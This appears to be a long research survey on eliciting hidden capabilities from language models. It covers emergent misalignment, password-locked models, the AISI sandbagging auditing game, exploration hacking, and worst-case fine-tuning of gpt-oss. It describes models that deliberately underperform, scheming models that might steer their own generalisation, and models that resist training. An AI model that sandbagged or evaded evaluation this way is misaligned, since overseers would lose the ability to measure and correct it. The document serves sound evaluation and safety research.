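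The second account fits the Sokoban results, where models learned to ignore instructions that never varied. The subject of the medical data never varies either, so a model can learn to ignore it. The bad advice then extends beyond medicine, because advice can be bad on any subject.

The model also seems to have been capable of the general behaviour before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, and found a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and extracts the relevant part of the model's internal activity before any misaligned model exists.

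### Changing a disposition and eliciting a skill

Bad advice is an unusual thing to teach because a model that has learned to give it on medicine needs no further knowledge to give it on finance. Giving poor answers is a general tendency, which training can change across every task at once. A skill such as debugging laboratory protocols depends on particular facts and procedures, and may not share an underlying cause with other skills.

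This suggests the hypothesis that narrow fine-tuning transfers widely when it changes a disposition, and much less when it has to bring out separate skills. If that is right, a small elicitation set could be enough to reveal the abilities of a model with a general disposition to underperform, which would also explain how training on one subject can bring out hidden abilities in others. A small set would not be enough for a model that lacks this disposition but needs a different prompt or format for each skill.

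Removing misalignment seems to generalize as broadly as causing it. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 benign examples to suppress the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models on one combination of subject and task, then trained them on good answers from another. Nearly every combination brought misalignment close to zero. But these models had given good answers before the researchers misaligned them, so the second round of training only had to restore their earlier disposition.

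A disposition can also change while abilities stay much the same. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured both the models' misalignment and their ability to answer science questions, solve arithmetic problems and follow instructions. They scored the increase in misalignment from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.306 but lost only 1.7 points on the ability tests. Ministral-3-14B reached 0.565 and lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability.

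The two newest models hardly changed. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. The adapters in the Qwen model reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited their effect. Evaluators can't assume that a disposition will generalize in a new model as it did in GPT-4o.

When the effect spreads beyond the training subject, it can make a fine-tuned score too low. An elicitation set with unnoticed errors might teach a model to answer badly on subjects the set doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree.

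### How far the disposition spreads

Even emergent misalignment is not fully general. Askin and colleagues crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and found that misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. They also trained a Qwen model to match the outputs of another model that was misaligned on medical tutoring. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring questions and 45% of financial ones, but to only 26% of requests to summarise texts about sport. An evaluator who tested only for transfer between subjects could therefore overestimate how widely misalignment spreads.

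Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the training prompts. Prompts at a greater distance tended to get less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

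They also found that different datasets do not all cause the same internal change. In an Olmo model, the directions of change learned from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction reduced that model's misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A single "give poor answers" switch is therefore too simple an explanation, at least across formats as different as advice and code.

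Mixing in other training data can also confine a disposition to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) asked for answers in the form of a Python string, it gave misaligned answers to 25%. Turner and colleagues' mixtures confined the bad advice much less well, perhaps because code is easier to tell apart from conversation than medical advice is from financial advice. By the same mechanism, an evaluator who adds ordinary conversations to an elicitation set to protect a model's other abilities may limit the improvement to prompts that look like the elicitation examples.

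The system prompt used in training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including shorter reasoning and cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts. A behaviour spread less beyond its training prompt when that prompt moved the model further from its default character, with a correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. So evaluators who want an improvement to spread should probably avoid a distinctive system prompt during fine-tuning.

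### Evidence from training on skills

Some studies of skills find the narrow effects the hypothesis predicts. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same answers in one of four formats, such as plain text or a field in a structured file. Training could raise accuracy by more than 40 points in the practised format and have almost no effect in the others. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which studies models that choose between given options, reports gains mainly on the kinds of task covered by training, with little transfer to others.

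There is also evidence against a sharp division. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues used RL to train a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks, none involving programming. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software work, rose by 5.8 points. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test nearly doubled. The researchers attribute the gain to better working habits, such as keeping track of the overall goal and checking results, but they did not isolate the cause, and they work for Surge AI, which sells training data. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports that training on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle raised accuracy on some shortest-path problems by up to 26.7 points.

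Such habits are closer to dispositions than to knowledge of a subject, so these results may fit the hypothesis after all. But many useful skills are partly dispositions. A model that fails to debug a protocol because it never checks its work might improve after training on spreadsheets, while one that can't connect a symptom with a faulty reagent probably wouldn't. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes the distinction between disposition and knowledge even less clear. With RL, large models nearly matched full fine-tuning through changes that often fit in less than a kilobyte, which leaves little room for new knowledge.

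How far narrow training generalizes may depend more on what the trained and untrained tasks already share inside the model than on whether we call the change a disposition or a skill. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with facts. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, so that Paris went with "crab" because it is in Europe. They trained models on some of the places without stating the rule, then asked about others, such as Munich. Across 70 relations of this kind and eleven models, the new labels carried over best where a simple linear classifier could read the underlying fact from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation between the two was 0.87 to 0.92. The model's accuracy at stating the fact was a poorer predictor.

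In a small network trained from scratch on artificial tasks, Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks the network had learned well, though they compared only six tasks. If the same holds for elicitation, narrow training is least likely to transfer to abilities that a model has learned only patchily, so a low score on those abilities is weak evidence that a better prompt would also fail.

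## Password-locked models: unlocking many subjects from one

If a model underperforms because of one general disposition, training it on good answers in one subject should restore its performance on the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training language models to hide abilities behind a password, fine-tuning them on correct answers from one subject, and measuring how much of the hidden ability came back across all subjects. Training on one subject usually worked about as well as training on all of them. This is strong evidence about password-locked models, but it is less clear how far it applies to models that nobody deliberately locked.

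### How a password lock works

A password-locked model learns two behaviours. It imitates a strong model when the prompt contains the password and a weak model when it does not. For problems x, the training set is

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}.

The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model could not treat any odd sentence in the prompt as the password.

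The password is itself a prompt, and it supplies none of the ability, so researchers can measure the ceiling by typing it in. Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the work, explains that the researchers therefore "know what to aim for" and can tell whether elicitation has succeeded. A convenient measure of success is the share of the gap that training closes:

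R = (S_trained − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked).

S_locked and S_password are the locked model's scores without and with the password, and S_trained is its score without the password after fine-tuning. If R is well below 100%, the fine-tuned score underestimates what the model can do, and an evaluator without the password would have had no way to notice.

Greenblatt and colleagues built locks for four main tasks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects ranging from virology to law.

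| Task | Problems | Model that hides the ability | Weak model it imitates | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's reference explanations |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

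The researchers first trained each weak model to imitate the strong one, so that it made genuine but poor attempts. They also used different problems for locking, unlocking and testing.

When the demonstrations came from the whole task, very few were needed. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because each one-letter answer carries little information. Krasheninnikov says that eight examples were enough to recover most of the performance on MATH. Eight solutions can't cover everything from geometry to probability, so this suggests that the effect of training spreads beyond the material in the examples.

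### 512 demonstrations from one domain

To test this directly, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 good demonstrations from one domain and compared them with models trained on 512 from all domains.

| Locked ability | Domains | Training on one domain compared with all |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, by category | Algebra; geometry and precalculus; number theory and probability | Equally good |
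| MATH, by difficulty | Levels 1–2; 3; 4; 5 | Equally good |
| MMLU, by subject | Science and computing; biology, medicine and psychology; law and business; everything else | Usually close, but depends on the subject |
| Programming and MATH in one model | Programming; MATH | Similar |

On MATH, the locked model solved roughly 3% of problems without the password and about 45% after training on any one category, unlike the invented example with four slices, where training on slice A did nothing for the other three. Transfer between programming and mathematics is more surprising than transfer within MATH, because those two tasks require different kinds of answer.

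A model with one password for everything might have a single internal switch, which would make transfer easy. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained other models with a separate password for each domain. The geometry password unlocked only geometry, and the model was trained to keep answering badly when given that password with an algebra problem. Training on one domain still restored performance on the others about as well as it had in the single-password models.

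The separate locks were weaker, however. When the domains were difficulty levels, the model solved about 31% of MATH problems without any password and roughly 50% with the right ones. It probably could not distinguish level 3 problems from level 4 problems reliably enough to treat them differently. The locks by category are a better test because algebra and geometry problems look different.

Two other features of the experiment could have made transfer look better than it was. The main scores average over all domains, including the one used for training, but transfer remained strong when Greenblatt and colleagues left that domain out, even with far fewer than 512 demonstrations. They also chose how long to train by comparing test scores at three stopping points. An evaluator with data from only one subject could not compare scores on the others, though a choice among three is unlikely to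 explain such a large effect.

Most of the transfer was also between subjects that share a format, since every MMLU question is multiple-choice and every MATH problem calls for a worked solution. In a separate experiment, the format was the password. One model solved MATH problems well in English with standard mathematical notation, but badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. A few correct solutions in the second format restored its performance there. Chapman's chess models did not recover in the same way in the format that suited them less, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had never learned to play well in it, whereas the locked model had learned to do badly in only one format.

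### Demonstrations from a domain left out of the locking

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock models with demonstrations from a domain that the locking had not covered. For example, they left algebra out of the locking data, so the model never saw a bad algebra answer, and then fine-tuned it on good ones. They found that this "isn't very effective". The lock had spread to algebra anyway, and the model needed about as many algebra demonstrations to recover as a model whose locking data included algebra.

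The detailed results cover only scores on the omitted category, which recovered at about the normal rate. They don't show whether geometry also recovered, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out transfer from a domain outside the locking data. The paper's summary could nevertheless give the impression that training on algebra left the other categories locked.

It does show that underperformance can spread to other subjects as readily as its removal can. A model trained to do badly in some subjects may also do badly in one it wasn't trained to fail, so a low score there doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

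The experiment also did not test an important case, in which a model does its best in the subject for which an evaluator has demonstrations but underperforms in another. Such a model is already likely to give good answers in the first subject, so training on them would correct little. This is why Redwood Research asks whether the training tasks would reveal the same faults as the test tasks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on other tasks did not improve a model's performance on the one task where it underperformed.

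### Weak demonstrations and deeper locks

Broad transfer doesn't help if the demonstrations are poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on weak demonstrations from Llama-7B, the models stayed below their actual ability. They still did better than Llama-7B, and the researchers suggest this is because a locked model can't easily copy all of a weaker model's mistakes.

Explaining faults in code was an exception even with good demonstrations. The strong behaviour came partly from reinforcement learning, which had produced better explanations than imitating the reference answers could. Training on the reference answers therefore left a large gap. Training on the strong model's own explanations closed it, but an evaluator would not normally have access to them.

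Without any good demonstrations, RL recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse on MATH when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never produced a correct solution.

Another concern is that fine-tuning might easily remove the locks because fine-tuning created them. In a few cases, training on the *weak* model's own answers slightly raised scores, which suggests that almost any further training could disturb some of these locks. Good demonstrations raised scores much more.

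To test deeper locks, the researchers trained networks with 18 million parameters to apply a sequence of functions, drawn from a set of 32, to four numbers. Without the password, the networks had to treat half of the functions as if they did nothing. Some networks learned the task before the lock, while others learned both together from the start. The second group did unlock, but needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level. This makes it less likely that the main results depend entirely on a superficial lock, though networks this small are weak evidence about large language models.

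### Why one subject may be enough

Redwood Research gives a general reason to expect that a few examples will be enough. A model that deliberately underperforms has to follow some reasoning, such as "I am being tested, so I should do badly." If dropping this reasoning would make the demonstrated answers more likely, training will probably remove it. "Do not underperform" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", and a handful of examples can teach a model to stop refusing requests. If the same reasoning causes bad answers in every subject, removing it in one should help in the others.

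A simple formula shows why the number of causes matters. Let s_j be the model's strong score on subject j, w_j its weak score, and g a number from 0 (locked) to 1 (unlocked). If one cause controls everything, the score on each subject is

S_j = g·s_j + (1 − g)·w_j.

Training on good answers in any subject pushes the shared g towards 1, which raises every score. If each subject has its own g_j, training on biology changes only the value for biology. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to create several such values by using separate passwords, but the models still behaved as though the subjects largely shared one.

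Work on models' internal activity supports the idea of a shared cause. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a locked model's activity with and without the password. From the average difference, they calculated a direction v at each layer. They then replaced the activity h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v,

where t is the value found along v when the model answers honestly. This changes how far the activity lies along one direction and leaves everything else alone. In a small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved it about 60% of the way, then rose sharply.

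A direction calculated from school science questions also restored hidden answers about hazardous biology. In models locked on two sets of questions, applying a direction from one set to the other closed 91–98% of the gap on average, depending on model size, compared with 87–99% when it was applied to the same set. The direction therefore seems to represent withholding an answer, whatever the subject.

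But a direction taken from a model told to answer badly recovered almost none of the lost performance in a model trained to answer badly, so the method did not work across different causes of underperformance. The analogy with fine-tuning is imperfect, since training can produce a new direction. Still, a model might underperform in chemistry for one reason and in hacking for another, and demonstrations in chemistry would not necessarily fix both.

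Redwood Research also notes that randomly choosing which tasks to train on doesn't guarantee that training will address the cause of underperformance. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them. One of the other five tests whether the model can secretly cooperate with another model. If the model underperforms only on that task, nothing in the training set will correct it. A model that hides so few abilities may be detectable from an odd pattern of scores, while training is more likely to correct one that hides many. But evaluators can recognize an odd pattern only if they can predict what the scores should look like.

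### Salience

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural hidden abilities may be less "salient" than those in their locked models, meaning that good answers may be less readily available to the model, even relative to other answers it is unlikely to give. The locked models had trained on many strong answers right alongside the weak ones, so a few demonstrations may have been enough to indicate which of two well-practised behaviours to use. A model that has never practised the good behaviour as such might need many more demonstrations.

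They use the same idea to explain the transfer between MMLU subjects. Correctness in general may be more salient to the model than correctness in biology, even when the prompt names the subject, so biology demonstrations teach it to be correct about everything. This is plausible for exam questions, but the equivalent is less clear for an ability that depends on an unusual prompt format or on combining several skills.

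The researchers therefore consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate underperformance. This limits how far the results apply to narrow elicitation sets, because most of the failures in chess, Sokoban and reversed facts were not deliberate.

A model that underperforms deliberately may also differ from a password-locked one. In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt note that a scheming model (one that pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) would have to work out the good behaviour for itself instead of learning it from examples. They still think about 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the gap for such a model on a set of tasks as narrow as MATH. They are more cautious about transfer, where their results may be too optimistic because a scheming model might have some influence over how it generalises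 from new training, while a password-locked model has none.

There may be a way to measure salience before relying on it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) let training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights. Behaviours that a model already had in some contexts emerged under this restriction, while new ones mostly did not. They tested a Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, a habit that only a large search over prompts had revealed. Training 5% of the weights produced 64% of the score for this behaviour that training all of them did. The figure was 0% for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at the user, which the same search had not found. These are all habits, so the method would need a separate test on abilities.

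### Harder locks and held-out questions

Later studies report less consistent results for fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* introduced a harder lock that combines a password with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it in programming. These results concern the lock's strength and don't show whether training on one subject unlocks another.

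Le and colleagues compared fine-tuning and their own method on eleven models with ordinary password locks. On school science questions held out of training, fine-tuning closed 90–103% of the gap and their method closed 94–101%. (A value above 100% means the model did better than with the password.) The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the fine-tuning result confirms that fine-tuning works on new questions of the same kind. The evidence for transfer between subjects comes from their own method. Neither method worked on a rebuilt version of the circuit-breaking lock, where fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap.

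*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against treating a fine-tuned score as the upper limit of what a model can do. The researchers told models to underperform, fine-tuned them on correct MMLU answers, and tested them on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests: WMDP, which covers knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking, and ARC, which covers school science. They also tried putting five examples in the prompt without training.

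| Model | Test | Told to underperform | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | MMLU | 24% | 16% | 68% |
| Mistral-24B | WMDP | 25% | 20% | 59% |
| Mistral-24B | ARC | 17% | 6% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | MMLU | 27% | 73% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | WMDP | 30% | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | ARC | 18% | 87% | 77% |

Training on MMLU clearly carried over to the other tests. But on all three tests, including MMLU, Qwen's fine-tuned score was about ten points lower than its score with five examples, so the fine-tuned score was not a valid upper bound.

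The shortfall was larger on two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Five examples in the prompt gave scores of 58% and 51%, while full fine-tuning gave averages of 28% and 18%. Such a prompt would probably not have worked on Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU models, because they had learned to answer badly even after a correct example.

Too little training data may explain part of the shortfall. Niyigaba and colleagues compared different amounts of data, some as small as four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock MMLU. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for one of the locked models. An evaluator who fine-tuned that model only once could have reported almost any score from near zero to well above 40%.

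## The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game: two models, opposite transfer

Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models underperformed in nearly every subject, so good demonstrations in any one subject had underperformance to correct. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* covers a harder case. It was published in December 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic. They studied one model, Cedar, that underperformed on many tasks, and another, Oak, that underperformed only on a hacking exercise. Fine-tuning Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score considerably. Fine-tuning Oak on a reasoning question did not raise its hacking score, but a single hacking demonstration more than doubled it.

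### The game

A red team built five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform. The other three were "benign". A blue team of three or four people, who did not know which models were which, had to estimate the probability that each one was underperforming on each test. To win, they had to assign at least 90% to both underperforming models and at most 50% to each benign one. In the first phase, they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect internal activity, and they judged one of the five models correctly. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models, and they judged two correctly. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports ten detection methods, some of which the researchers tried only after the game.

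The tests were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), BigCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and 78 challenges from Intercode CTF. In these "capture the flag" hacking exercises, the model runs commands on an isolated computer to find a hidden piece of text.

Cedar and Oak both came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Both were password-locked.

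### Many passes over one transcript

For each test, the blue team looked for a question that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 consistently got right and the model under investigation consistently got wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on only one transcript, of a successful attempt by Opus. The team set the learning rate by hand so that the model would master the question about halfway through training. They tested versions saved after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 passes over the transcript and kept the one that improved most on the test.

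The rules allowed up to sixteen demonstrations. The blue team used only one because they expected it to improve benign models less than more would, while still removing deliberate underperformance.

| Model and test | No password | With password | After one transcript from the same test | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 90% | 92% | 89% |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench | 44% | 48% | 53% | 48% |
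| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31% | 58% | 59% | 56% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Oak, BIG-Bench Hard | 80% | 80% | 87% | 88% |
| Oak, BigCodeBench | 53% | 54% | 59% | 48% |
| Oak, GPQA Diamond | 49% | 51% | 54% | 48% |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28% | 41% | 64% | 56% |

Assuming the password was the best available prompt, the fine-tuned score was a valid upper bound in all nine cases. In each case, the training transcript came from the same test the researchers then used to measure the model.

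### Transfer to other tests

To measure transfer, the researchers took the version that had improved most on its own test and ran it on the others. Let θ₀ be the model before this training and θᵢ the version trained on a transcript from test i. The transfer from test i to test j is

T(i → j) = S_j(θᵢ) − S_j(θ₀).

Choosing the saved version with the best score on the training test tends to exaggerate the improvement on that test. It does not exaggerate improvement on the other tests in the same way, because the researchers did not use those scores to choose.

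| Model | Transcript from | Tested on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | GPQA Diamond | Intercode CTF | +17 |
| Cedar | GPQA Diamond | Tic-tac-toe | +41 |
| Cedar | Tic-tac-toe | The other tests | No significant gain |
| Oak | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard | +7 |
| Oak | BIG-Bench Hard | Intercode CTF | 0 |
| Oak | Intercode CTF | Intercode CTF | About +35 |

Answers to science questions contain little that would teach a model to search a computer for hidden text or play tic-tac-toe, so Cedar's improvement on both suggests that training removed a shared cause of underperformance, as it apparently did in the earlier password-locked models. Training on any test except tic-tac-toe carried over strongly to the others.

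Even for Cedar, transfer did not give a valid upper bound on its ability. The science transcript raised its Intercode CTF score to about 48%, ten points below its score with the password. An evaluator with no hacking demonstrations would have found that Cedar was underperforming but underestimated what it could do.

Training on tic-tac-toe may have failed to transfer because the opponent always responds to the same moves in the same way. A model can win every game by repeating the moves in the transcript, so training can succeed without improving anything else. One benign model, Baobab, went from 28% to 98% on this test after training on a single game. The Sokoban models that learned to ignore unchanging instructions used a similar shortcut.

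Oak's results fit the expectation that training a model on a subject where it is not deliberately underperforming will do little to correct underperformance elsewhere. Even the seven-point gain in reasoning probably had nothing to do with Oak's password, since Oak scored 80% on that test with or without it. The original Llama scored 88%, so training on the transcript may have repaired a side effect of the training that produced Oak.

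The two models also differ in ways other than breadth. Oak often failed at hacking because it gave its tools badly formed commands, and the reasoning and coding tests do not involve tools. Perhaps Oak needed to see correct commands and would have improved after training on any other task that included them. Cedar improved at hacking after a transcript without tools, but it may have been failing for a different reason. Training Oak on an unrelated task with tools would help settle whether it needed to see correct commands.

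The blue team also tried to change the models' behavior more generally by fine-tuning them on about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests also fell, so the training did not stop the models from underperforming. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities through fine-tuning, though often with training data much closer to the tests.

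### Why the auditors judged Oak benign

Before they could fine-tune, the blue team estimated a 75% probability that Oak was underperforming on Intercode CTF, because it had repeatedly failed to use its tools and one prompt change had raised its score by eight points. Their overall probability that Oak was underperforming was 93%. This counted as a correct verdict, but it partly reflected a mistaken suspicion about Oak's reasoning score.

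In the second phase, the blue team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools. Instead, they took the versions of Oak trained on reasoning and coding transcripts and ran them on Intercode CTF. Seeing no improvement, they lowered their probability that Oak was underperforming to 45% for that test and 49% overall, the latter just low enough to count as judging Oak benign. The researchers trained Oak on an Intercode CTF transcript only after the game. They believe the resulting gain of about 35 points would have convinced the blue team that Oak was underperforming.

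The same substitute for direct training had worked on Cedar. After the first phase, the blue team had called Cedar the only model that should be deployed and put their overall probability at 25%. The gains in hacking and tic-tac-toe after training on a science question helped raise it to 96%. A large gain on an untrained task is therefore informative, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is already doing its best, because a model that underperforms only on that task can also show no gain.

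### Benign models also improved

A gain on an untrained task does not prove deliberate underperformance either. The blue team also had a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they knew to be benign. Training it on a coding transcript raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by 9.8 points, about as much as training it on a BIG-Bench Hard transcript. Training on BIG-Bench Hard raised its coding score by 5.5 points, compared with eight points from training on coding. Its other gains from transfer were generally small.

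Training on the evaluated task caused false alarms too. Baobab gained ten points on GPQA Diamond after training on a GPQA transcript. Partly because of this gain, the blue team kept their probability that Baobab was underperforming on the benchmark at 90%.

These false alarms matter less to an evaluator who only wants an upper bound. They are also some evidence that narrow training can transfer in models that were never locked. The evidence is limited because a small model may instead have learned from how Claude works through problems.

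In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on their own study, Taylor and Bloom argue that password-locking has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation. In both cases, a change such as a different system prompt makes the model perform better. They think the researchers should have trained the benign models on the tests before the game to remove any under-elicitation, or required the red team to build models that understood they were underperforming. Training the benign models first would have made the two groups easier to tell apart, but real auditors cannot assume that someone has already brought out everything an honest model can do.

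### How much of Oak's gain was elicitation?

The password raised Oak's Intercode CTF score by 13 points, from 28% to 41%, while training on one transcript raised it by 36, to 64%. Measured as a share of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, as in the earlier password experiments, the recovery was

R = (64 − 28) / (41 − 28) ≈ 277%.

Training may therefore have taught Oak something as well as removing its underperformance. The original Llama's score suggests a more detailed explanation, dividing the 36 points as follows:

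- The 13 points up to 41% are performance that the password could restore.
- The next 15 points, up to 56%, are performance that the original Llama showed but Oak did not show even with its password. The training that produced Oak had probably lowered its performance in both conditions.
- The last eight points go beyond the original Llama. The same kind of training raised the original model from 57% to 63% in a separate comparison, so most of this may be an ordinary benefit of the demonstration.

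This only compares scores, and Oak did not necessarily recover in these stages. Chance could also explain part of the last eight points. With 78 challenges and one attempt at each, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and choosing the best saved version biases the result upward.

On this reading, the known password could not recover at least 23 of the 36 points, but only about eight of them exceeded the original model's performance. The other 15 of those 23 points are hard to classify. Training could have restored an ability that remained in Oak's weights but that the password did not unlock, or retaught one that Oak had partly lost. In either case, 64% is a safer upper bound than 41%, although the 36-point increase overstates how much ability was hidden behind the password.

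### Training on the evaluated task

The researchers recommend that developers investigate whether they can train models on correct demonstrations of a dangerous-capability test before running it. Developers would not have to decide which models are underperforming, because they can give every model the same training, and an improvement in a benign model does not invalidate the upper bound. Prompting was much less reliable in this study. When the blue team tried 16 system prompts on the five models, some benign models improved more than Cedar did.

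Taylor and Bloom call it "disappointing" that training on unaffected tasks did not help Oak, because training on the evaluated task will often be difficult. Perhaps nobody can write an ideal demonstration for open-ended research. If the model reasons at length before answering, demonstrations from another model may disrupt its way of reasoning and lower its score. If nobody can reliably judge the results either, evaluators can't use reinforcement learning and have to rely on transfer from tasks they can check.

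When evaluators train a model on the task they are testing, it is also unclear how broadly to define that task. The successful transcript for Oak came from Intercode CTF, and the researchers measured the improvement on other challenges from the same collection. They did not run a second hacking test, so their results don't show whether the improvement would extend to different tools or a longer attack on a realistic network.

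Like password-locked models, Cedar and Oak may be poor stand-ins for models that underperform for reasons of their own. The red team made both from the same Llama model, and the whole study, including a practice game, covered only ten models and one blue team. All the tests had answers that a program could check. Much of the evidence on transfer comes from experiments run after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming and where.

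Taylor and Bloom add that Cedar and Oak probably don't understand that they are underperforming. Taylor and Bloom have released another model, Willow, that is more likely to understand this about itself, but it was not ready in time for the game. Training Willow on one task and testing it on others would show whether this understanding makes transfer easier.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Le and colleagues' method of changing a model's internal activity helps explain the difference, although they did not test Cedar or Oak. Their strongest transfer results came from models that, like Cedar, underperformed both on the questions used to calculate the change and on the questions where it was applied. When the researchers calculated a change from one locked model and applied it to a separately trained one, it closed only 48–76% of the gap on average, depending on model size.

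They also used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer badly whenever its prompt suggested it was being evaluated. It scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with one. Their method closed nearly the whole gap in this model and in two from other families, so a shared internal cause can also exist in models without explicit passwords. But when they trained a model to underperform while writing longer answers, the method failed in three of four usable runs. A cause that is easy to correct in multiple-choice answers may be harder to correct in work that takes many steps, such as Oak's hacking task.

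Reinforcement learning may not solve selective underperformance either. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes test models that resisted this training on targeted tasks while keeping or improving their performance on others.

In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues still described supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted way to recover hidden abilities. Taylor and Bloom ask how training Oak on tasks where it already does its best could remove its underperformance on other tasks, and that question remains open. Le and colleagues' method does not resolve it, because the method needs examples of both good and bad behaviour with the same underlying cause, and Oak's reasoning answers contain no examples of the bad behaviour.

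## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss and METR's review

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 117 billion parameters, and relied partly on fine-tuning to decide that the release was safe. Anyone can download the model's weights and retrain them, and OpenAI can't take them back. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace as saying the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do.

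OpenAI compared the results with a level of danger it calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either subject.

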